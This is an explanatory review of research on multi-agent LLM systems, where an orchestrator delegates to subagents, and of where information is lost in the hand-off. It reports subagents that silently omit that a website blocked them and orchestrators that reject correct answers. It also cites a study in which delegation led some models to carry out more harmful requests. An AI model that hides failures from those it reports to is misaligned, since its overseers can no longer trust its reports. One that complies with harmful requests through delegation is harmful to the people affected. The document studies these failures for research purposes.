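The lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish and couldn't redirect one partway, so a subagent that started in the wrong direction kept going, like an option that has to run to its end. Anthropic advised against the design for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. In June 2025, it thought this included most programming.

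### Searching directly or through subagents

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested delegation on tasks that should suit it. Each request asked for several independent facts of the same kind: the publication years of five books, the ages of the winners of a Nobel Prize, the economic growth rates of four countries or the launch years of four products. They compared four set-ups:

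- **No tools:** One model answers from memory.
- **Single agent:** One model answers and can search the web itself.
- **Forced delegation:** An orchestrator without web access sends each item to a subagent that can search.
- **Optional delegation:** The orchestrator may answer an item from memory or delegate it.

The orchestrator and its subagents always ran on the same model. The researchers used four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, and a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters.

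Each dataset had two versions. One covered facts, mostly from 2014 to 2019, that predate the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates their training data ends). The other covered facts from 2025 and 2026, which the models couldn't have learned in training. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Set-up | Facts before the cutoff | Facts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
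| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The single agent did almost as well on new facts as on old ones. The orchestrator that was forced to delegate matched it on old facts but scored 9 points lower on new ones. A shortage of searches can't explain the gap, because for five books the single agent could make 10 searches, while the orchestrator could call subagents 10 times and each could make 2.

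The effect of forced delegation differed greatly between models. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates fell from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 with forced delegation, and its accuracy on recent books fell from 0.91 to 0.60. These two results, out of sixteen combinations of model and dataset, account for more than half of the average gap of 9 points. The Qwen model did better with forced delegation in six of its eight tests. Over all 32 tests, forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21, better in 10 and equally well in one, so it gave no reliable benefit on these tasks.

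Letting the orchestrator decide whether to delegate didn't help. It answered about a fifth of the items from memory, sometimes wrongly. For example, gpt-oss-120b dated the novel *The Room on Rue Amélie* to 2021 and attributed it to the wrong author. When it had to delegate, it found the correct year, 2018.

### The novel that became a film

A typical request in the book dataset asked for "the release year for each of the following" and listed the titles without identifying them as books. Orchestrators often added their own assumption about the type of work. For example, *The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, but GPT-5 told its subagent to look for "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The subagent's searches turned up the novel three times, but it had been told to look for a film, so it guessed 1913. The orchestrator used that year in its final answer.

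In a request to a subagent, GPT-5 also described *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, as a song by the band Lord Huron. The subagent correctly replied that the song came out in 2015, so the error was in the orchestrator's request, not in the subagent's execution.

With older books, the details an orchestrator adds to a query usually do no harm and can help. For example, one orchestrator added the author's name, Kristen Ashley, to a query about the novel *Sebring*, which helped its subagent find the right book. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right for 93 per cent of the older books but only 6 per cent of the recent ones. It kept adding details even when it did not recognise the titles.

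A single agent also makes wrong guesses, but it can compare the search results with the original request and correct itself. Under delegation, neither agent can make that comparison, because the subagent lacks the original request and the orchestrator lacks the search results. The standing instructions may have made the guessing worse by requiring the orchestrator to make every subproblem "self-contained", which is hard when it has only a title and can't look it up.

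Most of the loss arose when GPT-5 passed the request on. When it worked alone from the same requests, it got 91 per cent of the recent books right. A clearer request would also have prevented these mistakes.

### Failures that go unreported and answers that go unused

Information can also get lost on the way back up. In one growth-rate task, the orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors, but the subagent didn't mention this in its answer. The orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same block.

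Websites refused the single agent on 13 per cent of its page visits, compared with 17 per cent under forced delegation and 20 per cent under optional delegation. The single agent got about 73 per cent of the affected items right, while the delegating systems got 54 and 52 per cent. The affected items may have differed between set-ups, so harder questions may explain some of the gap. Delegation could also contribute, because an agent that meets a refusal can try another source, but an orchestrator that isn't told about the refusal may not look for one.

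An orchestrator can reject a subagent's correct answer. In one case, a subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator, running on gpt-oss-120b, wrote from memory, "I think 'A Gathering of Shadows' was published in 2022", and concluded that the subagent was wrong.

This example is unusual, as orchestrators openly challenged only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of correct answers. They more often sent the same task out again without comment, after 6.4 per cent of correct answers about old facts and 8.8 per cent of those about new ones. This mostly adds time and expense, though GPT-5 did it for up to 54 per cent of tasks in one dataset.

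### Repairs by instruction

Stojanovska and colleagues tried two simple repairs. They first told subagents to report any page they couldn't open, and tested this on growth rates.

| Model | Set-up | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | Forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 |

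GPT-5 improved but stayed far below the 0.89 it reached alone, and gpt-oss-120b got worse. The dataset has only 30 requests, so changes of this size could be due to chance.

They also told agents not to repeat a search in different words. The share of repeated searches fell from 19.4 to 17.7 per cent for the Qwen model but rose from 4.4 to 6.6 per cent for GPT-5.

Stricter rules would cause other problems. Banning assumptions would stop the orchestrator from adding an author's name that would help. Requiring it to accept every answer would let a subagent's mistakes through. Sending it everything the subagent read would restore the missing information but fill up the context that delegation was meant to keep short. The researchers suggest training models specifically to delegate, or finding ways to pass on selected evidence and failures.

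The tasks were also short and simple. A single agent looking up five books doesn't accumulate a very long context, so the tasks barely tested delegation's main advantage.

### Details lost on the way to a programmer

When a web search produces a wrong answer, it is often hard to tell which missing detail caused it. Missing details are easier to measure in programming, because a program that needs a particular name either contains it or doesn't. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked models to build AI agents for simulated business customers. For example, one agent had to check documents for breaches of company policy, and another had to turn recorded phone calls into structured records.

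In the researchers' own set-up, an orchestrator interviews the customer and a coding subagent writes the program. Each call to the subagent starts a new conversation, although the files it has written remain. The orchestrator's standing instructions specify the exact format of incoming documents, including that the contents are in a field named "file_data". The subagent learns this only if the orchestrator passes it on.

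In one build, the orchestrator told the subagent that the document text "is whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote a program that looked for fields named "content", "data" and "b64", so it never read the document it was supposed to review. That build scored 0.37 out of 1, while a similar build in which the orchestrator mentioned the file data scored 0.50.

For each failure of this type, the researchers searched the records for the missing field name and assigned one of three causes:

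- **Hand-off loss:** The orchestrator had the name but never included it in a message to the subagent.
- **Elicitation gap:** The orchestrator never obtained the name from the customer.
- **Implementation error:** The subagent received the name and still got it wrong.

A hand-off loss occurs when the orchestrator leaves out a name that it could have copied into its message to the subagent. An implementation error occurs when the subagent carries out the task. An elicitation gap arises earlier, between the customer and the orchestrator. The count of hand-off losses is probably too low, because a name that the orchestrator passed on only after the subagent had written the code is classified as an implementation error.

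Hand-off loss affected 29 of the 292 builds, or 9.9 per cent. In all 29, the lost information concerned the field for incoming documents. Of these builds, 24 came from the policy-checking task, whose description had no section on the interface. The phone-call task, which included a direct instruction to decode "file_data", had only one such loss. As with the sentence missing from Mars Polar Lander's software requirements, the information existed one level up but didn't reach the people or program writing the code.

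Policy-checking builds with a hand-off loss averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for those without one. Losing the field name can't explain all of the difference, because weaker models lost it more often and also tended to build worse programs. The table shows the losses in the 18 builds per model that had to read documents. The last column gives each model's best overall score in this set-up, which counts the worst of three builds on every test case.

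| Model | Builds with a hand-off loss | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 18 | 55.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 18 | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 18 | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 18 | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 18 | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 18 | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 of 18 | 0% |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the strongest models are largely immune to this loss. The trend is clear, although Opus 4.8 lost the name and Kimi K3, which scored lower overall, did not. The samples are also small. A model that lost the name in a tenth of builds would still have about a 15 per cent chance of completing 18 builds without losing it.

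Field names are the easiest kind of detail to trace. An orchestrator can also leave out a business rule or something the customer said, which can't be found by searching the code. The researchers think such omissions may explain part of the remaining difference between Opus 5's scores in their set-up and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The proposed fix is to give the subagent the interface description as a file, so that nobody has to retell it. When Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 worked in their makers' own programming tools, the agent read such a file itself, and it read its documents in all 54 relevant builds. Anthropic recommends a similar method for returning results, in which subagents save large outputs to files and send the lead agent a reference. This avoids a "game of telephone" in which each retelling can lose a little more information.

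Neither repair helps with information that the orchestrator never obtained. The simulated customer revealed many requirements only when asked, and even Opus 5 drew out 65 per cent of them, compared with 83 per cent for human builders. When the researchers gave the models the full specification at the start, scores rose by 7 to 20 points in all four comparisons. They didn't test whether these gains exceeded the normal variation between builds, but much of what went wrong seems to have happened before the orchestrator delegated anything.

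### A taxonomy of multi-agent failures

These failures fit into a broader classification in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which examined seven popular frameworks for building systems of several language-model agents. The published version derives 14 types of failure from a close reading of 150 records of these systems running. Annotators agreed well on how to classify the failures, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

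The 14 types fall into three categories. The table gives some examples as *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes them. It also gives each category's share of failures, from *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which appears to draw on an earlier version of the work.

| Category | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring explicit task instructions, repeating steps without progress | 42% |
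| Misalignment between agents | Going ahead despite ambiguity, withholding relevant information, disregarding another agent's input | 37% |
| Checking the result | Stopping too early, approving a wrong output | 21% |

The searches in *Lost in Delegation* include an example of each type in the middle row. An orchestrator went ahead with an ambiguous title, a subagent didn't report that a website had refused access, and an orchestrator ignored a correct date. The categories describe behaviour but don't measure how serious each type of failure is. A missing field name can ruin a whole program, while a repeated search may only waste a few seconds.

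The taxonomy also reflects the systems of its time, which used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents shared a workspace, and argues that three of the 14 types, including repeated steps, don't arise when every agent has its own context. That claim seems too strong for orchestrators and subagents, since Stojanovska and colleagues found repeated searches more often with delegation than without it.

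Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argued that better models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy" and that the organisation of the system matters too. The results from *AppSci-Bench* suggest that better models can remove at least one kind of loss without any change in organisation. Similarly, *The Harness Effect* (2026) found delegation to subagents reliable only with the two strongest models, which scored 0.86 and 0.85. The fast, cheap models scored between 0.42 and 0.45.

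Delegation can weaken or strengthen refusals of harmful requests, depending on the model. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that four of six models carried out more such requests under delegation and two carried out fewer.

### When delegation helps

A comparison between one agent and several is fair only if both have the same budget. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on four of the benchmark's eight task types. On long survey articles, the model scored 26.2 alone, 31.3 alone with as much money for revisions as a team would have used, and 40.5 as the orchestrator of a team.

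The team also did better than the single agent at answering questions about many long documents and at collecting facts from across the web, but not at finding the causes of software failures. The team's advantage may come partly from variety, because the orchestrator could choose subagents from six models while the single agent used only one.

On the full benchmark, a language model graded how well each orchestrator split up the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. The orchestrators scored lowest overall on combining the results. Running more subagents at once didn't guarantee faster work. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with fewer.

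Gao and colleagues also improved the orchestrators by giving them notes from earlier runs, which raised GPT-5.4's score from 48.2 to 54.7 for long articles and from 10.0 to 16.4 for finding software failures. The most useful notes described what each subagent's model did well and badly. Leaving them out lowered the average score by 2.5 points, more than leaving out the advice on how to organise the work. SayCan's value function gave its planner similar information about a robot's skills.

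An orchestrator also has to recognise when it would do better to work alone. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 166 office tasks, judged in advance that 89 called for subagents and 77 didn't, and compared each model's decisions with these judgements. For the tasks where the model delegated, the last two columns below compare its results with those of the same model working alone.

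| Model | Delegated when it wasn't needed | Didn't delegate when it was needed | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | Lower | Higher |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | Lower | Higher |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | About the same | Higher |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | Higher | About the same |

Across all 166 tasks, most of the six open-weight models succeeded more often and in fewer steps when they could delegate, but they cost more. Qwen3.8-Max's success rate, for instance, rose by 10.2 percentage points for an extra dollar per task. Both closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, did worse and cost more with delegation than without it. Kimi K3 was the only model to improve on every measure. Its success rate also rose by 10.2 points, and it cost 40 cents less per task.

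Kimi K3 may have had an advantage because Ding and colleagues built their test on Kimi Code, which is made by the same company. In *AppSci-Bench*, the closed models generally did better in their own makers' tools than in an unfamiliar one, so their poor results here may partly reflect the choice of tool.

Good decisions about when to delegate don't guarantee a better result. Ding and colleagues gave one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a prepared plan that specified when to use subagents and for what. The model followed the plan closely but succeeded only about as often as it did alone. On the tasks it solved with subagents, it needed about 13 per cent fewer steps but cost about 3.2 times as much. The extra cost might be acceptable when time is short.

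The researchers also compared all 1,328 pairs of runs, with and without the option to delegate, and classed 625 as beneficial and 703 as adverse. The main agent had done the whole task itself in 305 of the beneficial cases and 254 of the adverse ones, so those results can't be attributed to subagents' work. Excluding them leaves 320 beneficial cases and 449 adverse ones.

When delegation helped, it was mainly because subagents kept bulky material out of the main agent's context or worked in parallel. Delegation often did harm by adding unnecessary work. When a model with subagents failed a task it had solved alone, the cause in more than half the cases was a subagent's failure that spread to the final result.
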